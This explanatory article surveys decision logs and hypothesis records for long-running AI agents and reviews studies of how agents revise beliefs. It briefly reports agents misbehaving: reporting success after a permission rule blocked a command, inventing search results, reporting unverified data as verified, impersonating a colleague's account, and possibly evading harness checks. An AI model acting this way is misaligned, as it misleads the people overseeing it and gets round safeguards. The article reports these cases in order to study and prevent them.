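# Decision logs and hypothesis records for AI agents that revise their beliefs

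## What are decision logs and hypothesis records?

A decision log is a record of the choices an AI agent makes during a task, with the reasons for each, the evidence at hand and the alternatives. A hypothesis record is a stored claim under test, such as "the disk is full", with the evidence for and against it, its current probability and its status (open, accepted or rejected). Both differ from the event log that almost any server program writes, which records what happened and when, but not why. Such records are of little use to an agent that answers one question and stops, but they are useful to one that works for many hours, because it acts on conclusions it reached hours earlier, some of which will be wrong.

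### Agents, harnesses and trajectories

An "agent" here is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, receives their results and chooses again. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any operation the model can request, such as a shell command, a web search or a database query. The model only produces text, so a second program, called the harness (or "scaffold" in some papers), has to supply its input, run the tools and store the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. An agent's records also depend on both, because a model may write excellent notes that the harness never shows it again.

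A trajectory, or trace, is the full sequence of an agent's messages, actions and observations in one run. It records what the agent claimed as well as what happened. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent whose last message says a flight is booked, when the only way to confirm that a reservation exists is to check the database.

### Why a long run needs notes outside the model

At each step, the harness passes the model a text called the context, which has a maximum length. Accuracy suffers well before the context reaches that limit. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on summarising agents' histories, cites reported losses of between 13.9% and 85% as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there. The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the history and the agent continues from the summary instead. *Slipstream* describes compaction as now a routine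 part of long runs rather than a last resort.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured what a summary loses. They took 200 tasks in web search, software repair and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, had one of twelve models cut the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the same agent continue. The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Cutting the history to a tenth is harsh, and the summaries probably don't account for all of the loss, because an agent that succeeds three times can fail the fourth and each continuation got no more actions than the original run had needed from that point.

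The results for each kind of task are more informative than the average. In web search, success fell from 52.9% after an early cut to 34.6% after a late one, while in software repair it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. Chen and colleagues attribute this largely to where progress is stored. A repaired file stays in the repository whatever happens to the history, but a search agent's findings exist mostly in its context. When they gave the coding agent the half-finished repository and no history, it still solved 71.9% of the tasks after a late cut, and adding the summary raised this by 14 points. They note that the agent cannot recover earlier decisions, rejected alternatives or unresolved next steps from the repository. These are roughly what a decision log records.

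Summaries can also turn guesses into stated facts. Of the continuations that stopped too early, 57% had started from a summary with what Chen and colleagues call premature commitment, such as an unsettled hypothesis recorded as established, compared with 46% of those that ran out of actions.

The prompts that harnesses use to request summaries may be part of the cause. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 summary prompts from widely used agent systems and found requests for decisions or next steps in 21 of them. These requests lead the summarising model to add its own plans to the facts, and the agent cannot later distinguish those plans from facts. In one popular system's summaries, up to 67.7% of the open to-do items had no source in what the environment had returned, compared with 3.4% of the entries listing exact identifiers. In one task, a user wanted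 to send a friend the film titles that the friend had requested. The summary shortened this to "send the list", and the agent sent every title it had found.

Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs and found that in 29 of them the fatal action carried out a specific summary entry. Successful runs presumably follow summary entries too, so the count alone is weak evidence. They got better evidence by deleting the entries without a source, after which the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three repeated runs rose by 2.1% to 8.9%.

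Agents also pass work to other agents and to later sessions. Anthropic describes sub-agents that use tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments) on a search and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. An Anthropic engineering post on building whole applications with agents describes an earlier harness that cleared the context entirely and started a fresh agent with a written handoff. Claude Opus 4.5 made those resets unnecessary, so some of these methods compensate for weaknesses that later models lack. The later harness still used compaction, and its planning, building and testing agents still passed work to one another through files.

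The remedy is to keep records outside the context. An agent can write a notes file that the harness reloads later, or the harness can store everything. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the session as an "append-only log of everything that happened", so the harness can add entries but nobody can change or delete them. The harness can fetch any part of this log later.

That is an event log. It keeps details that a summary would lose, but people may still be unable to find the reasons in it. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers, some of whom leave agents running for 19 hours or more. All 12 had trouble reconstructing what the agent had chosen and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had capped a sample at 20 when it should have been 2,000.

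### One moment, three records

Take an invented case. A nightly data job fails at 02:00, and an agent has the task of getting it running again. It weighs three causes:

- H1: the disk is full.
- H2: someone changed the database password.
- H3: a new release of the software changed the file format.

The agent reads the disk as 40% full and finds that the password works. It concludes that H3 is true, and at 02:40 it decides to roll back the release (reinstall the previous version). Later it learns that the disk reading came from another machine.

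The records of 02:40 might look like this:

| Record | What it holds | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Event log line | 02:40:12, rollback command, finished without error | What happened, and when |
| Decision log entry | Choice: roll back the release. Reason: H3 is the only cause left. Evidence: disk 40% full, password works. Alternatives: free disk space; wait for the engineer on call | Why the agent took this action and passed over the others |
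| Hypothesis record | H3, the new release changed the file format. Evidence: H1 and H2 look false; no direct check of a file. Probability: 0.9. Status: accepted | What the agent held to be true, how firmly, and on what grounds |

The disk reading came from the wrong machine. If the harness stores a machine name with every command, the wrong name has been in the event log since the agent took the reading, but it is one line among thousands and nothing connects it to the rollback. The decision log entry makes that connection because it lists the disk reading among its evidence. The hypothesis record shows that H3 never had any support of its own. The agent reached it by eliminating the alternatives, and one of the two eliminations relied on the disk reading. H1 is therefore open again and the 0.9 for H3 has to come down, although H3 may still be true. Programs that work out such consequences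 automatically date back to the 1970s and are known as truth maintenance systems.

TechTarget, a trade publication, makes a similar distinction in business software between audit trails and decision trails. An audit trail can show who did what, when and with whose approval. A decision trail must also show the evidence available, the uncertainty the system reported and what the human reviewer saw. TechTarget's main example is hiring, where a recruiter may approve a candidate based on a summary that software wrote.

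*The Testimony Record* (Clifford, 2026) proposes a file format for such records, with separate entries for beliefs, evidence, conflicts and decisions. Each belief at the format's second level and above carries a list of its evidence, which may be empty. Clifford argues that a system with no way to write "believed, and nothing supports this" will invent support to fill the field. This is a designer's reasoning rather than a measured result, and the document is one person's unfinished draft. But H3 shows why the option is useful, since an entry marked as having no direct evidence might have prompted someone to open a file before rolling anything back.

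Decision logs in use can be quite simple. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes an agent that reviews a person's smartphone reminders and decides whether to add, change, keep or remove each one. On each run, it logs the period of data it examined, its decision on each reminder and its reasoning. The agent's instruction file determines what it records, and users can edit that file. The trial had only one user, who was also one of the system's developers.

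### Why a chain of thought is not a decision log

A decision log differs from a chain of thought, the working text in which many current models reason before they act. A chain of thought has no fixed fields and no identifiers that later entries can refer to, and an idea the model drops halfway may sit next to the one it acts on. It may also be deleted during a task, since Anthropic lists old "thinking blocks" and old tool results among the things a harness may trim from the context to save room.

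People who read an agent's logs afterwards may never see the reasoning behind its decisions. *GH-AWTrace* (2026), a dataset of logs from agents that run on the code-hosting service GitHub, comes with a warning against treating the visible messages as complete prompts or private reasoning. In one of its examples, a permission rule blocks an agent's command, and the agent writes that it will use a different approach, then reports success a moment later. A reader can see that the agent changed its approach, but not which other approaches it considered, if any.

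A record written to be kept has a date, a fixed form and an expected reader, which make it easier to use. But the agent writes the entry for an audience, perhaps after making the choice, and this gives a further reason to doubt it. Whether or not a text was written to be kept, it can't establish by itself that the stated reason is faithful, meaning that the reason actually produced the choice.

### Older records of reasoning

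Scientists have long kept laboratory notebooks in which they date each entry and cross out mistakes so that the old text stays legible. In AI, the ancestor of these records is DENDRAL, which Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Djerassi developed in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules from mass spectra (measurements of the masses of a molecule's fragments). It generated candidate structures, compared them with the spectrum and eliminated those that didn't match, and a chemist could inspect every step. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) contrast DENDRAL with today's agents, whose reasoning is largely hidden. To study that reasoning, they had to label the steps of finished runs as hypothesis, evidence, test, update and so on. The comparison is a little generous to DENDRAL, since it worked on a narrow problem with rules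 that people had written for it. But because DENDRAL reasoned by applying those rules, a trace of them accurately showed how it reached its answer, whereas an agent's written account of its reasoning may be wrong. Engineers have also recorded the reasons for their designs for decades, and software teams now write short versions called architecture decision records.

### Two purposes

These records let other people check the agent's reasoning and let the agent correct itself, but a record that is good for one purpose may not be good for the other.

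Suppose the agent posts a clear account of the rollback to the engineers' ticket system, and the next compaction leaves only "cause: file format changed" in its context. An engineer who reads the ticket in the morning can see that the conclusion depends on the disk reading and can check that reading. The agent never loads the ticket again, so it has the conclusion without the evidence for it. When it learns about the other machine, it can't tell that the news bears on its conclusion.

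Or suppose the agent keeps a small file with one line for each hypothesis, and overwrites the probability whenever new evidence arrives. When it learns about the disk reading, it reopens H1, checks the right machine, finds the disk full and repairs the job. But the engineer who wants to know why the release was rolled back at 02:40 opens the file and finds H3 at 0.05, with no record that it was ever 0.9.

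## Do agents change their minds when the evidence contradicts them?

In the runs that researchers have examined, agents regularly collected evidence against a belief and carried on as before, though the measured rate depends a good deal on the method of counting. The agent in the earlier example did reconsider, reopening H1 as soon as it learned that its disk reading came from another machine. If agents reliably revised their beliefs this way, hypothesis records would mainly serve the people who check their work.

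### Scientific agents that leave results unused

Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks mostly required carrying out a known procedure, such as a molecular simulation, while others required working out something hidden, such as the ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule or the wiring of a resistor network. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which date from 2024 and 2025. Each model ran in two simple harnesses. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool requests in a single stream of text. In the other, it requests tools through the provider's structured interface.

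To study the reasoning, they took 626 of the ReAct runs and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label them in two passes. In the first pass, it marked steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments (interpretations of a result) or commitments to an answer. In the second, it drew arrows from a hypothesis to its test, from a test to the evidence it produced, from evidence to whatever it informed or contradicted, and from an old hypothesis to its revision. It had to support every label and arrow with a quotation from the run. A program could then search the graph for fixed patterns. Evidence counts as ignored if it informs no later step, and a hypothesis counts as an untested claim if it has no arrow to a test. H3 in the data-job example would be an untested claim, because the agent never opened a file to check the format.

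| Share of runs with the pattern | All runs | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Untested claim | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief updated in the whole run | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Belief revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw a contradiction and still kept its belief. It was identifying a compound from its spectra and proposed an isopropyl ester. It simulated the ester's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. It wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but two messages later it submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer, reasoning that simulations can have errors.

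The percentages are easy to misread. They count runs in which a pattern appears at least once, so a run with thirty results counts as ignoring evidence if just one goes unused. This may be partly why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best and made the most tool calls, has the highest rate of ignoring evidence. The labelling rules also counted every tool output as evidence, presumably including messages that a file had been saved. That would help explain why the rate was higher on procedural tasks (82%) than on tasks that depended on a hypothesis (60%). The 71% of runs without an updated belief include runs in which the first hypothesis was right.

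The labelling method could also have missed some uses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the runs, was told to leave out an arrow when it was unsure, and it saw each run in windows of 20 messages, so a result that the agent used much later could look unused. Three experts reviewed 25 runs and agreed with 95.7% of the model's annotations, but they were reviewing annotations it had made, so their agreement is probably weak evidence about the arrows it left out. The paper's appendix also gives conflicting figures. Its table has Claude Sonnet 4.5 revising a refuted belief in 41% of runs and GPT-4o in 21%, while the accompanying text has 4% and 1%. In both sets, agents ignore evidence more often than they revise a refuted belief, but the exact rates are doubtful.

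### Is the model or the harness responsible?

A hypothesis record is part of the harness, so it matters whether changing the harness can improve an agent's reasoning. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better harnesses alone cannot repair the reasoning of the agents they studied. They tested each model on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires and estimated its abilities from the answers. They then fitted a statistical model that predicted success on the tasks from these abilities, the task, the harness and the length of the tool descriptions. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

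The figures describe variation in success, not in how often agents revise beliefs, so they don't support so broad a conclusion. Each share also depends on what the experiment compared. The three models differed widely in ability, while the two harnesses differed mainly in how the model phrased a tool request. Neither harness kept a structured record of hypotheses, so finding out whether one helps would require experiments that add it. When the history no longer fitted in the context, both harnesses shortened older tool results to 100 characters, which would have removed much of the evidence the agent was supposed to use. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that their scores show what minimal harnesses achieve, not what is possible with better ones.

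Another of their experiments gives better evidence about wrong beliefs, because it needs no labelling. They chose tasks that an agent solved in some attempts and failed in others, and started new runs with part of an earlier run in the agent's history. The harness repeated every tool call in that part so that the environment matched the history. Some agents received the first one or two steps of the earlier run, and others received all but the last one or two.

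On procedural tasks, giving the agent one or two steps from a successful run raised its success rate. On the spectra and ion tasks, the rate rose only when the agent received nearly the whole solution. When agents received nearly all of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or less on the spectra and ion tasks but stayed at 40% or more on a procedural machine-learning task. So an agent that inherits mistaken reasoning on a hypothesis task rarely abandons it. The mistaken reasoning may not explain the whole drop, since a failed run on the ion task could also have used up some of the limited sample. Still, an agent that receives its predecessor's notes is likely to accept the errors in them.

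### Failed runs that contained the evidence

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for where such errors begin. They took 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems from two public collections. In most of them, the agents had to answer questions by searching the web and using tools. A separate instance of Claude read each run in full and filled in a form with 38 fields, including the earliest fault that contributed to the failure, any evidence against it, and what the agents did about it.

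The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, or at about step 9 in a run of 50. The failure usually became visible only after another two-thirds of the run. In 42% of runs, the fault was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, an agent had invented something, such as the result of a search it never made, and in another 11%, it had misread or dropped an observation.

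In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared in the trajectory before the failure, and in 32 of those it was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on, together 88% of the 68. In one run, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. The two groups probably need different remedies. The harness could show the evidence again to an agent that never mentioned it, but an agent that acknowledged it needs something that makes it reconsider the belief.

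An agent or tool detected a problem in 29 runs, and the agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. None of these responses completely removed the wrong belief or other faulty state, and only 4 removed part of it.

The data job shows why a new plan doesn't help. Suppose the disk is full, but the agent has accepted H3, the hypothesis that the new release changed the file format. It rolls back the release, and the job fails again. The agent sees that its plan hasn't worked and makes another. But it still treats H3 as a fact, so it considers only actions that make sense if H3 is true, such as going back to an even older release or converting the files. These fail too, because the disk is still full. The agent blames each failure on the latest repair and tries another without questioning H3. It gets out of the loop only when it withdraws H3 or rechecks the disk reading that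 H3 rests on.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern in Magentic-One, whose lead agent keeps a progress ledger and can detect when it is looping. The new plans changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, and the loop came back in a different form. They judged that returning the agent to an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and the agent would have followed the same instructions again.

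In an example from a different collection, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent's screen showed evidence that the message had gone to the wrong person, but the agent never went back to check whether it had asked Alex.

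Wang and colleagues sampled only failures, which leaves out any agent that noticed its mistake, corrected it and finished the task. The 72% and the 88% therefore don't measure how often agents in general ignore contrary evidence. The sampling also nearly guarantees the finding that no response removed the faulty state, because the form records a fault only if its consequences reached the failure. Agents in these runs did correct some errors. The collections include human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 11 of those the fault on the form came later than the labelled one, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and then failed for another reason.

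The annotation is also open to doubt. Wang and colleagues did not measure agreement between Claude and human annotators using the same form. They did compare Claude's answers with the existing human labels, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs. Many of the Magentic-One runs also ended abnormally. In 25 of the 58 runs in the public collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent, and the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Some of those agents might have used the contrary evidence if they had continued.

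Wang and colleagues also asked which safeguards would have addressed each fault. In 74% of runs, their annotator named an independent judge that reads the unused evidence; in 43%, checking beliefs against the environment before acting; and in 38%, storing the source of every fact. Storing sources was most often the most direct remedy, mainly because a harness that refuses claims without a source would have rejected the invented facts. These are judgments about old runs, and nobody has rerun the agents with the safeguards in place.

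### Changing the evidence and watching the answer

Reading a finished run can't show whether an agent's answer depended on the evidence, because the agent may cite a result that didn't affect its answer or use one it never mentions. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) point out that two agents could write the same trajectory and give the same answer on the original data, but behave differently if the data changed. No evaluation of the original run alone could tell the two agents apart, so Zhang and Li changed the data.

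The study used 18 multiple-choice questions about published data on gene activity in individual cells. For each question, the researchers fixed in advance a statistic that identifies the answer the data support, and made three altered versions of the files. The first only shuffled and renamed entries, so the answer stayed the same. The second removed the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. The third reversed the evidence, for example by swapping the values of two genes, so that the data supported a different option. The researchers recomputed the statistic on every version to check that each change had worked. Every run started fresh, and the agent did not know the files had been edited. The models included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, so these results apply to models of 2026.

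Shuffling the data changed the answers no more often than simply repeating a run did. The other changes should have moved the answers, but often didn't. The figures for the Claude agents, which include the older Claude Haiku 4.5, are these:

- With the original data, they scored 95%, and with no data at all they scored 83%.
- With the evidence withdrawn, they still earned 77% of the credit for the original answer. Only 35% of runs stated that the data couldn't decide the question, and 84% of those gave the original answer anyway.
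- With the evidence reversed, 61% of runs followed it to the new answer and 30% kept the old one.

Zhang and Li counted an answer as grounded in the evidence only if the agent answered correctly on the original data, reacted when they withdrew the evidence, and changed its answer to match when they reversed the evidence. By this measure, the Claude agents scored 41% and the GPT-5.6 agents scored 33% and 35%, so the problem isn't specific to one company's models.

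In one case, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from a dataset and asked which gene marks a certain type of cell. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that PECAM1 was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". This was a sensible guess, since the agent had to choose one of four options. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", agents chose it in 57% of the runs with withdrawn evidence and never with the original data. Credit for the old answer fell from 77% to 31%. The answer format had therefore hidden some of the agents' doubts, and a hypothesis record without a status such as "undecided" could also hide doubts.

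Reversed evidence is harder to excuse in this way, because the data did support one of the options. But the agents may have had good reason to distrust the data. Zhang and Li changed one dataset so that a well-known gene was active in cones instead of rods, two types of light-sensitive cell in the eye. Claude Sonnet 5 concluded that the column was probably mislabelled and answered "rods" based on established biology. A biologist might do the same, since a labelling error is more likely than a discovery that overturns the textbooks. But a careful biologist would also report the conflict, and most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned one. Even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, agents followed it only slightly more often, in 67% of runs.

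Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes to test whether prior knowledge was responsible. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, about chance level, while their accuracy with data hardly changed. The agents followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. So they could analyse the data well enough, but their prior knowledge had often overridden the result. Stronger models may be more prone to this because they know more. The smallest Claude model, Haiku 4.5, followed reversed evidence in 72% of runs, compared with 52% for Sonnet 5, but with 18 questions the margins of error overlap.

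Each run ended with a short file, much like an entry in a hypothesis record, that gave the answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, a judgment on whether the data supported the answer, and a statement of the evidence. Mean confidence fell from 90 with the original data to 69 with the evidence withdrawn and 77 with it reversed. Agents said the data fully supported their answer in only 13% of the runs that kept the old answer after a reversal, compared with 84% of the runs that followed the new evidence. A harness that compared each answer with the agent's judgment of its support could have flagged many of the doubtful cases.

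The usual ways of scoring agents wouldn't have caught the ones that ignored the reversed data. In nearly nine out of ten cases, an agent that followed the data scored below one that ignored it, because the benchmark's answer key still had the old answer. A language model that judged the agents' working against the same key made the same mistake almost as often. It did much better when it was instructed that matching the key was not enough.

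These experiments tested whether evidence can override what a model learned in training, not whether an agent will give up a conclusion it reached hours earlier in the same run. The agents never saw the original evidence before the altered version, and a typical run lasted less than a minute. The trajectory experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues comes closer to testing whether agents give up their own earlier conclusions, but it used older models.

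### Agents that change their minds too much

Some evidence points the other way. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) covers tasks in which a model receives experimental data in stages and searches many combinations for the best candidate. A second language model read the reasoning at each stage and estimated the probability that the first model assigned to each feature of the best candidate. The paper then applies two tests of rational updating.

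Both tests rest on the principle that a rational agent cannot predict the direction of its own next change of mind. If an agent says 20% but expects the next result to bring it to 35% on average, it should already say 35%. One test regresses each change in belief on the belief before it, and the slope, M, should be zero. A negative slope means that high probabilities tend to fall and low ones to rise, as they would if the agent had overreacted to earlier data. The other test computes Z = m̄ − r̄, where m̄ is the average movement of the beliefs and r̄ is the average reduction in uncertainty. Z should also be zero, and a positive value means that the beliefs moved more than the information gained justified. By these measures, the models overreacted to new data, and the paper rules out entrenchment, which is holding on to a belief against the evidence. But errors in the second model's estimates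 would also add movement and push the slope below zero, so some of the apparent overreaction could be noise.

These results may be compatible with those of Zhang and Li. In the biochemical tasks, each new batch of data is the main thing the model has to consider. But in a long agent run, the decisive result may be one line in a tool output requested for another reason. Agents may also update readily when they have no strong expectations, as they did when Zhang and Li hid the gene names, and resist updating when their expectations are strong. These explanations remain guesses, because no single experiment has varied both the agent's prior knowledge and the prominence of the evidence.

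Models also seem to revise their beliefs less accurately as an interaction goes on. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) tests models in games where they must infer something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy, from successive moves. It measures the correlation between each change in a model's belief and the change that Bayes' rule prescribes for the same evidence. The correlation weakened during play, both for stated beliefs and for internal beliefs, which researchers estimate from the model itself instead of its text. For internal beliefs, it fell below half its initial value by round 10 in simple games and by turn 3 in more complex ones. An agent that works for hours takes far more turns than that, though it rarely has an opponent.

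## What should an entry contain?

In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the trajectory contained evidence of the agent's mistake, but the agent did not use it. A record can bring such evidence back to the agent's attention only if a field links it to the belief it contradicts. Many formats have no such field, and the formats in use have little in common beyond a description of the agent's choice.

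### The architecture decision record

Software teams have the longest experience with short decision records. The engineer Michael Nygard set out the usual format, the architecture decision record or ADR, in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Each ADR is a numbered text file of one or two pages, stored beside the code, and each of its five parts answers a different question:

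- **Title:** which decision is this?
- **Status** (proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded): does it still hold?
- **Context**, in neutral language: what facts and pressures did the team face?
- **Decision**, in full sentences that begin "We will": what did the team choose?
- **Consequences**, including the bad ones: what did the team expect to follow?

Nygard was worried about newcomers who find a puzzling choice in a project. Without knowing the reasons for it, they can only accept or reverse it blindly. An agent is in the same position whenever it starts with an empty context.

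When a team changes a decision, it keeps the old ADR, marks it as superseded and adds a reference to the replacement. This rule would have helped the engineer in the data-job example, who found H3 (the hypothesis that a new release had changed the file format) at 0.05 with no sign that it had ever been 0.9. Marking the old ADR means editing it, so a strictly append-only log needs a variant in which the new entry names the one it replaces and the harness works out the old entry's status from that.

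Nygard's format has no separate place for alternatives, evidence or confidence. *Architecture Decision Record* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's software-design site, recommends listing every serious alternative with its pros and cons, the team's confidence, and any change that should make the team reconsider. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) describes a similar record for robots, in which each action comes with its alternatives, its rationale and the conditions that would have led to a different choice. An engineer can then find out why the robot stopped for a pedestrian and what would have made it continue.

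An entry that states when to reopen a decision may help agents more than people. *Coding agents love decision records* warns that an agent may stick to a recorded decision more rigidly than a person would. This is one practitioner's observation, but if it is right, an entry that gives only the decision could make a mistake harder to correct.

The ADR format also has no field for the earlier decisions that a decision rests on. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, measured how often teams leave these out. They collected 1,060 ADRs from 36 code repositories and called an earlier decision a premise of a later one if reversing the first would force a review of the second. Two Claude models then searched for the premises of 60 ADRs. The models agreed on how to classify 58 premises, 16 of which the later ADR never mentioned. For example, ADR 9 of a British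 government publishing tool records the decision to store every edition of a document in the application's own database. That decision relies on the local datastore chosen in ADR 2, but ADR 9 never mentions ADR 2.

The link to an earlier record needs a type, such as "rests on", because people cite earlier records for many reasons and an ordinary cross-reference doesn't show which one applies. Of the 60 existing references to earlier ADRs on which the two models agreed, they classified only 34 as pointing to a premise.

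The count of 16 is uncertain, because 4 of the 16 dropped out when Sandulu and colleagues removed one worked example from the models' instructions and ran them again. Missing links also seem to have done little harm in these projects. The researchers found only two or three ADRs still in force that depended on a superseded one, although they looked for unlinked cases in only 30 of 66 supersessions. Missing links could do more harm in an agent's log, because an agent may drop several hypotheses in one night, while human teams seldom reverse a decision.

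A program can recover some of the missing links later. The best of the models Sandulu and colleagues had planned to test found 85% of the agreed premises and two-thirds of the unnamed ones, but about a third of its suggestions were wrong. Having the agent write the link when it makes the decision takes less work.

### Decision logs for coding agents

*Decision log* (2026) describes a log that GitLab, whose platform hosts code and tracks the work on it, has designed for people and agents to share. Each entry has a description, a status (pending or decided), an author, a date and optionally the person who has to decide. Agents can write entries, people can turn a comment thread into one, and the harness loads the log whenever a chat session starts on the work the log covers. A later reader can see what is settled, who settled it and what is still open, but the reason appears only if the author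 puts it in the description. GitLab lists the design as "Still defining", so it may gain fields.

OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes a plan file for the company's coding agent, Codex. The file must include a log in which every entry gives the decision, rationale, date and author. Unexpected findings go into a separate section with short evidence, such as test output, but the prescribed format does not link a finding to the decision it influenced. The agent also revises the rest of the plan in place, so the file always shows the current plan but not necessarily the one the agent was following when it made a decision. OpenAI reports that a very similar file enabled Codex to work for more than seven hours from a single prompt, but gives no comparison with a run that lacked the file.

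*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes storing the record with the code change itself. In the version-control system git, programmers save changes as "commits", each with a message, and git already supports labelled lines at the end of that message. *Lore* defines labels for constraints, rejected alternatives, confidence, the reach of the change, how easy it is to reverse, instructions to later authors, and related commits. Two more labels record what the author tested and what they did not. In the data job, the label for untested items would have exposed the missing check of the file format. Stetsenko has outlined a six-month comparison of two teams but has not run it.

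### A reason for every command

The Epistemic Agent, an experimental coding agent, has the strictest rule. Every call to its shell tool, which runs commands on the computer, must include the command, a written reason and one of seven action types.

- `collect-info`: look at something without changing it
- `change-state`: make a lasting change that is part of the work
- `test-hypothesis`: run an experiment on a belief the agent currently holds
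- `verify`: repeat a known check on finished work
- `setup`: install or prepare something that the work needs
- `revert`: undo an earlier change that proved wrong
- `cleanup`: remove the agent's own temporary files

The type depends on the agent's purpose, which can't be recovered from the command alone. For example, running a program's tests is a hypothesis test if the agent expects a particular failure, and a verification if it is confirming that the work is done. The tools for reading and editing files require a reason but no type, because the tool already shows what kind of action it is.

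If the type is missing or unknown, or the reason is shorter than 20 characters, the harness returns an error and does not run the command. For a hypothesis test, the reason must also name the belief and the observation that would refute it. In the data job, that might be "H1, the disk is full; refuted if less than 95% is in use". This requires the agent to commit to what would count against the belief before it sees the result.

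The harness can also compare the declared type with the command. A call marked `collect-info` is mislabeled if the command deletes a file, installs a package or writes output to a file. A `revert` is suspect if it changes a file that isn't named in any earlier change. These checks require no understanding of the task, but an agent can get past them by accident or on purpose. For example, a command that runs a script may change a hundred files without containing any of the words the checks look for.

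The harness adds each accepted call and its result to an append-only journal, and rebuilds a readable report after every call. The report ends with a list of dead ends, taken from the `revert` entries. In one demonstration, a frontier model used eight tool calls to repair four bugs in a script that summarised customer orders. A weaker model failed at a task of this kind, and the cause was visible in its journal, where its reason for one test was that the data should contain four distinct customers. The instructions implied seven. Someone reading the reasons could have caught this error before the final check failed. These demonstrations had no comparison group of agents that gave no reasons.

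The developer acknowledges that a model can write a plausible reason for a bad command, that the checks are shallow, and that every call uses extra tokens. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) similarly holds that an agent's account of its reasons counts as evidence only when outside checks support it. The frontier model also mostly avoided the `test-hypothesis` type, which has the hardest requirement. The developer considers this honest because the model did not invent hypotheses to fill the field, but a model avoiding the extra work would behave the same way.

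An entry also has to record where each observation came from, to expose the mistake behind the wrong rollback. Complete reasons would not have prevented that rollback, because the agent could have given a good reason for reading the disk, named the observation that would refute its hypothesis, and still run the command on the wrong machine.

### Ledgers of facts and guesses

Other systems record what the agents know instead of each action they take. *Magentic-One*, by Fourney, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft (2024), describes a team of agents whose lead agent keeps two ledgers. One of them, the task ledger, separately lists given or verified facts, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses, followed by a plan. A later reader can therefore distinguish what the team has established from what it has only assumed, which wasn't possible with many of the summaries described earlier.

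The lead agent rewrites the progress ledger at every step by answering five questions: whether the task is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what instruction that agent should get. A counter goes up at each step where the team is stuck. After a few such steps, the lead agent considers what went wrong, updates the task ledger and makes a new plan. The other agents then start again with cleared contexts.

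None of the five questions is about whether a listed fact is still true. This may help explain the loops Wang and colleagues found, in which the new plan kept the belief that had caused the trouble. Fourney and colleagues did find that performance on a set of research questions fell by 31% when they replaced the lead agent with a simpler one that had no ledgers. But the simpler agent also lacked planning, loop detection and explicit instructions for the other agents, so the drop can't be attributed to the missing ledgers alone.

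Newer ledgers have stricter rules. In *Omni-Decision* (2026), the ledger starts as a checklist of the evidence that the question requires. The agent adds verified values and their sources as it works, and it can't answer while a conflict is unresolved. This might help an agent that acknowledges contrary evidence but carries on anyway. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), software checks that each ledger entry has an identifier, a task, an owner and a status. There are no other fields, so a reader can tell who is responsible for each task but not why anyone chose it.

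### Outcomes and contradictions

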